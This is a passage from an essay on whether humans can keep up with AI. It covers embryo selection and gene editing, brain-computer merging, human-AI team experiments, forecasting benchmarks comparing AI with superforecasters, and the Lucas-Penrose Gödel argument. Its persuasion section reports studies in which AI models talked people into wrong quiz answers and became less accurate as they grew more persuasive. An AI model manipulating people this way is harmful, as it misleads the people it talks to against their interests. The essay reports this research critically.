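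Shulman and Bostrom expect embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and large ones over many generations. They also discuss a faster method, in which scientists would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm. Scientists could then breed several generations of embryos in the laboratory within a few years, selecting the best each time, but the resulting child would still need twenty years to grow up.

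### Stronger genetic methods

Choosing whole embryos is a weak method because each embryo is a mixture. The one with the best overall score still has some chromosomes that lower its score, and its rejected siblings have better versions of them. Suppose scientists could instead pick the better of each parent's two copies of every chromosome. There are 23 pairs in each parent, so they would make 46 choices. If the chromosomes all mattered equally and the score explained 10% of the variation, the expected gain would be

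0.56 × √46 × 15 × √0.10 ≈ 18 points,

where 0.56 is the expected maximum of two draws. To match that by choosing whole embryos, a couple would need more than ten million of them.

*Methods for strong human germline engineering* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) reviews this and other ways to make large changes that children would inherit. He calls a method "strong" if it could add 30 IQ points or more, or greatly reduce the risk of several diseases. Some methods combine existing pieces of DNA, as chromosome selection does, while others edit the DNA directly. Benson-Tilsen, who says he is not a biologist, thinks several of them could plausibly become feasible within two decades, and that developing them would take much less effort than the Manhattan Project did.

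Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is getting a cell with the desired DNA into the right developmental state, which he considers harder than producing the cell or overcoming the weakness of polygenic scores. Chemical marks on a cell's DNA, and on the proteins the DNA is wound around, help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm acquire the right marks as they develop in the body. A stem cell grown and altered in a dish may have the desired DNA but the wrong marks, and an embryo made from it could die or develop a serious disease. Benson-Tilsen calls the solution "epigenomic correction". Moving intact chromosomes might largely avoid the problem, but nobody knows how to do that reliably either.

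Gene editing is further along than most forms of selection. Doctors already treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood cells, a change the patient's children do not inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, supposedly to protect them from HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. He had targeted a single gene, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each useful edit added, say, a tenth of an IQ point, a gain of 30 points would take 300 edits.

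It is also hard to know which edits would be useful. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant that predicts higher IQ may have no effect itself and only sit near the one that does. This doesn't matter when selecting a whole chromosome, which carries both variants, but an editor who changes the wrong letter gains nothing and may create a combination that has never existed in a person. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) reports a prediction that editing many genes at once in human embryos will become feasible within three decades.

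Even a technically perfect method might yield less than the formulas predict. Benson-Tilsen bases his calculations on a score that correlates with IQ at 0.4, and he says the gains would shrink in proportion if less of that correlation were causal. He also assumes that genetic effects simply add up. That assumption works well within the normal range, but a child with far more favourable variants than anyone who has ever lived would be outside that range.

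### Objections to choosing and editing children

Medical organisations mostly oppose using polygenic scores on embryos now. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that there was too little evidence of safety and benefit to offer the tests to patients, and it regards selection for intelligence as outside reproductive medicine. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop claims that it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest future IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

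Genes rarely affect only one thing, so parents who select for intelligence may unknowingly select for something else. Gusev gives a reason to think geneticists don't yet understand genetic scores for intelligence well enough to rule this out. In a UK Biobank study of cognitive ability, the direct effects of variants on the people who carried them had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in their parents. Taken literally, this means that variants that help children do better on tests also tend to make parents raise children who do worse. Gusev thinks hidden flaws in the data are a more likely explanation, but the same flaws would affect the scores that companies sell.

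The benefits would also be unequal. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* points out that researchers have built the scores almost entirely from people of Western European ancestry, so the scores may work less well for everyone else. IVF is expensive, and couples who don't medically need it would still have to go through it. Benson-Tilsen replies that stronger methods would eventually make the technology cheaper and more widely available. That may be true, but rich families would probably get it first, giving their children a generation's lead.

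Some people object to embryo screening even if it is safe and affordable. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that screening pressures parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. If everyone gains 5 points, nobody gets ahead, although society as a whole may still benefit from being cleverer. Catholic teaching condemns the practice because parents discard the embryos they do not choose.

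### Merging with machines

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect the cortex to computers outside the body, and that by 2045 this will have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold. Elon Musk has argued since at least 2017 that people will need to merge with AI to avoid becoming irrelevant, and that the main difficulty is the slow connection between them. On this view, people will do most of their thinking outside their brains, so the brain's slowness will not matter.

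But the brain would still hold the pair back wherever it had to take part. If it does a share s of the work at its old speed, and the machine does the rest k times faster, then the pair works faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / k).

If the brain's share of the work (s) is 10% and the machine is 1,000 times as fast as the brain (k), the pair is about ten times as fast as the brain alone. Raising k to a million hardly changes this, whereas a machine that could do all the work itself would be a thousand or a million times as fast. The merged person can keep up only if the brain's share falls almost to zero, and it is then hard to say what the brain contributes. Kurzweil does not mind this because he counts the artificial part as an extension of the person. That view of identity is coherent, but under it people keep pace with machines only because some machines are counted as people.

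The speed formula doesn't measure the quality of the work. A brain might contribute goals or judgement that take little time but improve the result, so the pair could do better work than the machine alone, even if more slowly. Whether people do contribute this is a question about human-AI teams in general, and building a faster connection wouldn't answer it.

### Cyborg horses

Yudkowsky and Soares support enhancing human intelligence, but they call trying to keep up with AI this way "doomed". They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle. But engineers would learn to build a fast car long before they learned to rebuild a horse, even if they had started work on the horse twenty years earlier.

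The history of horses and cars is a fairly good analogy for people trying to keep pace with machines. The Model T could do little more than 40 miles an hour, about the same speed a thoroughbred can reach over a short distance. Cars still won because they could keep going all day, factories could make millions of them, and later models were much better. Breeders had been selecting horses for speed for more than two centuries by the time the Model T appeared. Horses stopped getting much faster once selection had used up the easy gains, and the record that Secretariat set in the Kentucky Derby in 1973 stood for more than fifty years.

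The analogy is weaker in other respects. Speed is a single quantity, while people could fall behind machines at mathematics and stay ahead at something else. There is also no good evidence that people are as close to their limit as racehorses seem to be. The biggest difference is that people decide whether to build more capable AI, while horses had no say in whether anyone built cars. People can therefore try to slow AI development as well as enhance themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and want governments to stop AI development altogether.

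### How long would machines have to wait?

If machines stopped improving, people could keep or regain a lead with even a slow method. The wait would have to last until enhanced people were old enough to work:

| Method | Likely gain for a healthy person | Time until adults benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drugs | 2 to 3 points, for a few hours | None |
| Brain-computer interfaces | None shown so far | Unknown |
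| Embryo selection | 5 to 7 points at best | About 20 years |
| Strong germline methods | 30 points or more, in theory | About 40 years, if they take 20 to develop |
| Editing many genes at once | Unknown | About 50 years, if it takes 30 to develop |

For comparison, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment and had nothing to do with enhancing people. It is still one of the few cases in which a leading AI company has deliberately held back, and twenty years is about 170 times as long as six weeks.

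The delay may also slow AI by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is plausible, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and other companies are not waiting. A pause long enough for a generation of children to grow up would have to bind every company and country able to train advanced models, and last through several changes of government in each country.

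Some supporters of enhancement accept all this but have a different goal. The Berkeley Genomics Project, in a funding proposal on the website Manifund, argues that the only hope is to delay artificial general intelligence until people can work out how to make it safe, and that genetic engineering could produce people clever enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares also hope that smarter people could help find a way out. These people would need to solve a difficult research problem before anyone builds a superintelligence, not outthink one, so a few hundred exceptional researchers might matter more than the population's average IQ.

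However, smarter people could also build AI sooner, and the cleverest of them might not choose to work on safety. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if scientists began to work out how the brain stores thoughts, AI researchers might use the partial results before anyone had managed to improve a human mind. And if the pause ended when the first enhanced generation started work, with the safety problem still unsolved, machines could start improving again immediately, while the next enhanced generation would need another twenty years to grow up.

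## Do people who use AI stay ahead of AI on its own?

Most people who expect humans to keep pace with machines expect them to do it by using the machines, which is easier than improving the brain with drugs, implants or embryo selection. This keeps people ahead only if a person working with an AI does better than the AI alone. In chess, such teams did better for a while, but in most experiments since then they have not.

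### The argument from tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that people who use AI will stay ahead of AI on its own. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that knowledge and tools must explain why people today can alter the planet's climate when their distant ancestors, with much the same brains, could not. They consider AI another tool and conclude that, because people have absorbed every earlier one, people with AI will be able to do whatever AI learns to do.

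Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use it, even though they accept that AI will probably keep improving indefinitely. They make an exception for speed. In chess, they say, a person on a human-AI team can hardly do better than defer to the program. They think few real tasks are like this, and that engineers can handle them with narrow automatic tools. In a nuclear reactor, for example, automatic systems make the fastest adjustments while people control the whole.

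The idea of amplifying intelligence is older than most AI. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote about it in 1956. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, published a plan for "augmenting human intellect". He treated ability as a property of a system made up of a person and their language, tools, methods and training. To show how much a tool matters, he tied a pencil to a brick and measured how much this slowed down writing. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who proposed a "symbiosis" of people and computers in 1960, was less sure that the partnership would last. He conceded that machines alone might eventually do the best thinking, and guessed that this might take 10 years or 500.

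Licklider's doubt reveals a gap in the argument from tools. A microscope needs a person to look through it, so people can take credit for what it adds. But an AI agent can search the literature and run other programs on its own. We therefore need to compare an AI that has tools with the same AI and tools working with a person, and the history of microscopes is no evidence of what the person adds.

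Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of specifying what they want AI to do and overseeing its work. That may well keep people in control, but it doesn't show that people make the answers better. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect little from having a person approve every decision. They write that the person either ends up approving decisions without really checking them or loses out to a less safe system that skips the approval.

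### What a person has to add

A person with an AI can always tie with it by accepting everything it produces. To do better, she has to know something the AI doesn't, and she has to be able to tell when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI gets a share e of its answers wrong. The person corrects a share c of those wrong answers, but also spoils a share f of the right ones. The pair beats the AI only if

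e · c > (1 − e) · f.

An AI that is right 73% of the time gives 73 right answers and 27 wrong ones in 100 cases. If a person using it changes a tenth of the right answers to wrong ones, she loses about 7, so she has to correct more than 7 of the wrong ones to do better than the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, changing a tenth of the right answers loses more than 9, and there are only 5 wrong ones to correct. She then does worse than the AI alone even if she corrects every mistake.

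A person who corrects an AI's answers can start to make them worse overall, even if she is as good at her job as before. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she might change to wrong ones.

### Chess teams

Chess players were among the first to team up with computers. In 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both used computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

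In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament admitted any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They won largely because they knew which program to consult about which kind of position. They therefore met the second condition, telling when the AI is wrong, better than much stronger players did.

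The chess programs of 2005 had weaknesses that an expert could recognise, such as misjudging plans that took many moves to work. As programmers removed these weaknesses, people had less to correct. Players in correspondence chess are still allowed to consult programs, and the great majority of top-level games now end in draws. Human-computer teams probably stayed ahead of programs alone for about a decade after programs overtook unaided players.

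### A hundred experiments

Researchers have since tested people with AI on many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, found by searching more than 5,000 papers for experiments that measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together.

They looked mainly for synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. On average, the pairs did much better than people working alone, with a *g* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23.

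The average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed either one alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single study show the difference. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 percentage points better than the AI alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, barely better than chance, and 69% with the AI, which was 4 points worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, people can supervise an AI well mainly on tasks where they outperform it.

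The effect of pairing people with AI also depended on the task. It was negative (−0.27) when pairs had to choose among fixed options. It appeared positive (0.19) when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, but with only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its reasons, made no clear difference.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs. When a person and an AI are evenly matched, whichever scores higher does so partly by luck, and the pair has to beat that score. The experiments were also rarely designed to get the best out of both. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the job between the person and the AI in advance. Those showed a gain of 0.22, but three experiments are far too few to rely on.

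The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so none of them used an AI nearly as capable as those of 2026. Newer models could give better explanations, which would make them better partners. But they also outperform people at more tasks, and in these experiments people made the results worse on tasks where the AI was better than they were.

### Doctors with AI

Radiologists seem well suited to working with AI because they often know things about a patient that don't show up on an X-ray. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI's predictions, and sometimes the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had.

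The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. They gave its opinion too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, when both opinions were based largely on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either the AI or a radiologist, rather than both. The radiologists had knowledge that the AI lacked, but they could not tell well enough when it was wrong.

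Later trials used language models. Goh and colleagues published one in late 2024 in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. In a second trial by the same group, published in 2025, 92 doctors described how they would treat patients. GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by about 6.5 points, which brought them level with GPT-4 alone.

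People without medical training did much worse. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Language models on their own named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Many of those using the models left out important symptoms or missed the right answer when the model gave it.

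AI has done better in breast cancer screening. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women used AI to decide which scans needed two radiologists rather than one, and to mark suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. Final results in early 2026 showed that no more cancers than usual were found between screenings. This is good evidence that AI helps radiologists, but the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on what the AI would have done by itself.

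### A prediction that can fail

Narayanan and Kapoor back their argument with a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect this particularly when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. These tasks, in their view, have a large irreducible error, which remains however able the person or AI is, because the outcome is partly random. They think trained people are already close to that limit.

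Forecasters usually measure error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that an event really has a probability q, given everything anyone could know today, and that a forecaster says p. Her expected score is then

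q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's own error. If the true chance of an event is 70%, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, while someone who says 80% has an expected score of 0.22. Being off by ten percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.01, which is why it takes so many questions to tell good forecasters apart.

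In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor think the second term is already close to zero for the best human forecasters. Nobody can observe q for an election that happens only once, so the practical test is whether another forecaster, most obviously AI, can do much better.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with superforecasters, Tetlock's name for people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Every two weeks, AI systems answer 500 new yes-or-no questions about the future, so they can't have seen the answers in training. Software generates half of the questions from databases, for example whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. The other half come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events.

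In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The leading models were improving by 0.016 a year. The formula from the start of this discussion, G / d, then gives

(0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 = 1.25 years,

or parity in about January 2027. By fitting a line through the successive leading models, Houtan Bastani and colleagues arrived at November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

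In this calculation, d is the machines' rate of improvement, because the human rate is zero. The superforecasters answered their questions only once, in July 2024, and everyone has compared AI with those answers since, so the zero doesn't show that people failed to improve.

Parity came a little earlier than either estimate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. It scored behind the superforecasters, but an equally accurate system would fall at least that far behind by chance 41% of the time.

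By October, superforecasters and the best specialised AI were almost level on ForecastBench's own index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. He points out that all of these scores are much closer to guessing than to perfection. A large irreducible error would explain this, but so would people and machines both still being mediocre at forecasting.

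### Objections to the parity finding

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a human score from 2024 is no substitute for live human competitors. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The people in the 2024 round worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work together and update theirs, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals. People and AI have also answered different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

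Another objection is that with enough entries, one will eventually pass the human score by chance, as a forecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out. Companies keep submitting new systems, while the human score stays the same.

The market questions raise a further problem because the systems see the current market price with each question and can copy it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (August 2026) checked whether any entries had improved on the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none did significantly better.

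AI models forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench ran its own plain models on the same questions with and without it. They scored 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored about 70.9.

This is a serious objection to treating the market questions as a test of independent judgement, but it applies to people too. The superforecasters saw the market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. Before the correction, Dominus thought only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the market, with Cassi's system slightly ahead. The superforecasters' result rests on just 57 questions.

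Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI predicted US Federal Reserve decisions about as well as the market did, while relying heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have beaten the market on such decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a 100% chance of an interest rate cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one success is weak evidence. If the true chance had been 93%, a forecast of 100% would still have looked better 93 times out of 100.

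### Bots against professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human score by holding a new contest each season. Ten professional forecasters and many AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, usually by taking the median forecast of each group. In spring 2026 the two teams had 99 questions in common, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver.

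The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. A score of −20 means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability roughly 22% higher than the bots did.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
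| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

For the first year, the bots made no visible progress against the professionals, even though language models were improving quickly. They then closed nearly the whole gap within a year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest difference is well within what chance would produce between equal teams (p = 0.935). Individual professionals are still a little harder to beat than the team score suggests. Nine of the ten finished ahead of every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

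The spring result doesn't rule out a difference, because its margin of error was about 3.6 points either way. That margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 13 times as many questions, or more than four years of contests at three a year.

Some of the bots' success comes from speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writes that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. A year earlier, he had thought that AI was not close to the best human forecasters. He now thinks that people often use judgement in place of analysis they don't have time to do. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for speed covers much more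 than chess and reactors, because an AI that can check everything needs good intuition less.

### What would refute the prediction?

Parity between AI and people is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because if people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should catch up with them and then stop. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats the prediction as a good test for this reason, and expected in July 2026 that the answer would be clear within two years. To refute the prediction, AI would have to lead by a wide margin over several seasons, on political questions, against a team of people who can talk to each other and use ordinary software. A bot team that scored +20 against professionals on Metaculus, matching the professionals' lead over bots in mid-2025, would be strong evidence against the prediction.

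*AI and Its Consequences* set an earlier deadline, giving a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people working without AI. The best summer bot finished ahead of six out of ten professionals, but the professional team narrowly beat the bot team, so "meaningfully" is hard to justify.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* roughly estimates how much better than people AI could become at forecasting. It describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6% on sports results and film revenues. Skill may matter more in other fields, since sports leagues try to keep their games unpredictable, and professionals on Metaculus have already removed about three times as much uncertainty from political questions as the markets did from sport. The best small teams of forecasters also seem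 to beat ordinary professionals, which would mean those professionals have not reached the limit. Using several admittedly loose comparisons, the essay estimates that when a market gives a 50% chance to something that then happens, the best possible AI would have given it between 54% and 62% on average. It puts the chance that AI will go far beyond people at about 70%.

The margin of error in the spring contest implies that the human and AI teams typically differed by about a fifth in the probability they gave to the outcome, as if one had said 50% and the other 60%. If both had found the true probability, they would have agreed. Since they did about equally well overall, both were making errors that the other could have helped to correct.

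For the Brier score, there is an exact rule for how much two forecasters gain by averaging their answers. If one says p₁ and the other p₂, the average beats the mean of their two scores by

(p₁ − p₂)² / 4,

whatever happens. With forecasts of 50% and 60%, the gain is 0.0025. At parity, then, a person and an AI who sometimes disagree can beat both members simply by splitting the difference, and nobody has to know which of them is wrong. This is the best evidence that people still have something to add. But it is a small amount, an eighth of the gap that separated GPT-4.5 from the superforecasters in 2025.

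The benefit of averaging a person's forecasts with an AI's may not last long either. Equal averaging stops helping the AI once the person's Brier score is worse than the AI's by more than half the squared difference between their forecasts, a threshold of 0.005 here. At the 2025 rate of improvement, AI would gain that much in less than four months. Giving the person's forecast less weight would make the benefit last longer, and if AI really is near the limit, it may never get that far ahead.

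People may keep a larger lead on harder kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialists still rate AI below superforecasters on conditional forecasts, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Policymakers often need these forecasts. Both people and AI also do badly at predicting AI itself. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous mathematical problems such as the Riemann hypothesis) before the end of the year. Averaging a person's forecast with an AI's doesn't help when both make the same error.

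Even a permanent tie in forecasting would not prove the general argument about tools. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander would give Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit for such a tie. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast a close election, but it does not limit mathematical proofs or bridge design in the same way, so a ceiling in forecasting is little reason to expect one in mathematics or engineering.

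### Persuasion

The other half of the prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise this last condition because many experiments leave it out. Their example is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some of its tests only measured whether people believed a claim after talking to an AI. In others, the AI tried to persuade them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

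Most of the large experiments since then have the same limitation, including two from 2025 in which people lost nothing by changing their minds. In one, by Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated social and political topics online with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates that did not end in a tie. In the other, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Special training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate.

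*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closer to testing the prediction. People took a quiz and earned a bonus for correct answers, while a persuader tried to influence their answers by chat. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who was paid for succeeding. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points with Claude and about 8 with the human persuaders.

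That difference is large, but it does not refute the claim. The human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, not trained salespeople. The bonus was small, and people who did not know an answer had little reason to resist a confident suggestion.

In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by almost 20 percentage points. The AI's effect on people's attitudes did not predict its effect on their actions, so the earlier experiments on opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. In the same year Google DeepMind reported on nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Its model could influence choices in simulated investments, but had less success with health. Neither project compared the AI with professional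 human persuaders.

Signing a petition takes a few seconds, and losing pretend money costs nothing. A decisive test would compare AI with experienced salespeople or fraudsters and let the people they target lose enough real money to matter to them, but ethics committees would probably reject it.

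## Is there something minds do that no machine can do?

A contest between people and machines shows who is ahead at the time, and a new model can change the result within months. Some philosophers and scientists, however, claim that minds can do things no machine will ever do. If they are right, and those things are important, people will keep part of their lead however good machines become.

To show that human intelligence can keep ahead, an argument of this kind has to establish both that machines can't have some ability and that they would perform worse without it. Critics have mostly disputed the first claim. But several of the best-known arguments could be sound and machines could still outperform people at nearly everything.

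### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, exact enough that a machine can check every step. It is consistent if nobody can use it to prove both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to do simple arithmetic leaves some truths about numbers unproved. *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026) describes this as proof that mathematics can never have a "theory of everything".

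Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can double as a statement about proofs. For any system S of this kind, he could then construct a sentence G that means

"S cannot prove G."

Suppose S proved G. Because S can check proofs, it could also prove that a proof of G exists. But G means that there is no such proof, so S would have proved both G and its negation. Therefore, if S is consistent, it cannot prove G. That is what G means, so G is true.

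Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a fixed set of parts and follows fixed rules, so whatever arithmetic it can do corresponds to some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine cannot produce S's Gödel sentence as a truth.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything a mind can do.

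Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the new system has a Gödel sentence of its own, and adding that one creates another. Lucas also considered a machine that adds every new Gödel sentence automatically, and pointed out that even this machine has a Gödel sentence that isn't among those it adds.

Turing (1950) had already replied to such an argument. He imagined asking a machine whether another machine, described in the question, would ever answer "Yes" to anything. If the two machines are related in a certain way, the first either gives the wrong answer or never replies. Turing accepted this but pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that anyone who catches a machine out has beaten only that machine, since another may well answer correctly.

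Lucas replied that he was discussing only whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He agreed that machines are superior in some respects, and called the question they cannot answer "niggling". A machine could outperform every person at science, business and conversation and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. Such a machine would meet Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence without contradicting Lucas's paper.

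### Do people know that they are consistent?

Most critics reject the step in which a person sees that G is true. What Gödel's reasoning establishes is a conditional:

if S is consistent, then G.

S can also prove that if S is consistent, then G is true. (So S cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G, which is Gödel's second theorem.) A person gets further than the machine only if she knows that S is consistent. She may have good reasons to believe this of a simple system. But Lucas needs S to capture the person's own reasoning, so she would have to know that her own mathematical thinking is consistent.

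Lucas thought people could know that their own reasoning is consistent. People contradict themselves, he wrote, but only by mistake, and they withdraw one of the two statements when they notice. He also argued that anyone using an inconsistent system could prove anything, yet people don't believe everything. This is a good reason to think people don't knowingly accept contradictions, but it doesn't rule out a contradiction that nobody has found. Lucas himself gives the example of the common-sense theory of sets, or collections of things, which seemed obviously sound until logicians derived a contradiction from it.

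People can also be confident and wrong for a long time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Eleven years passed before anyone found the mistake. The article also describes the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's objection that if a formal system did capture a human mind, it would probably be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence, so we could be machines without being able to tell which machines we are.

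The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), comparing the argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He offered a sentence of his own: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so, but nobody would conclude that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers.

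The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures everything I can know for certain in mathematics. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so F must be sound too. Adding the assumption that I am F gives a larger system, F′, which is also sound. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though it includes everything I know. Penrose concluded from this contradiction that F does not exist. Chalmers argued that the assumption "I know that I am sound" leads to a contradiction by itself, so F may still exist.

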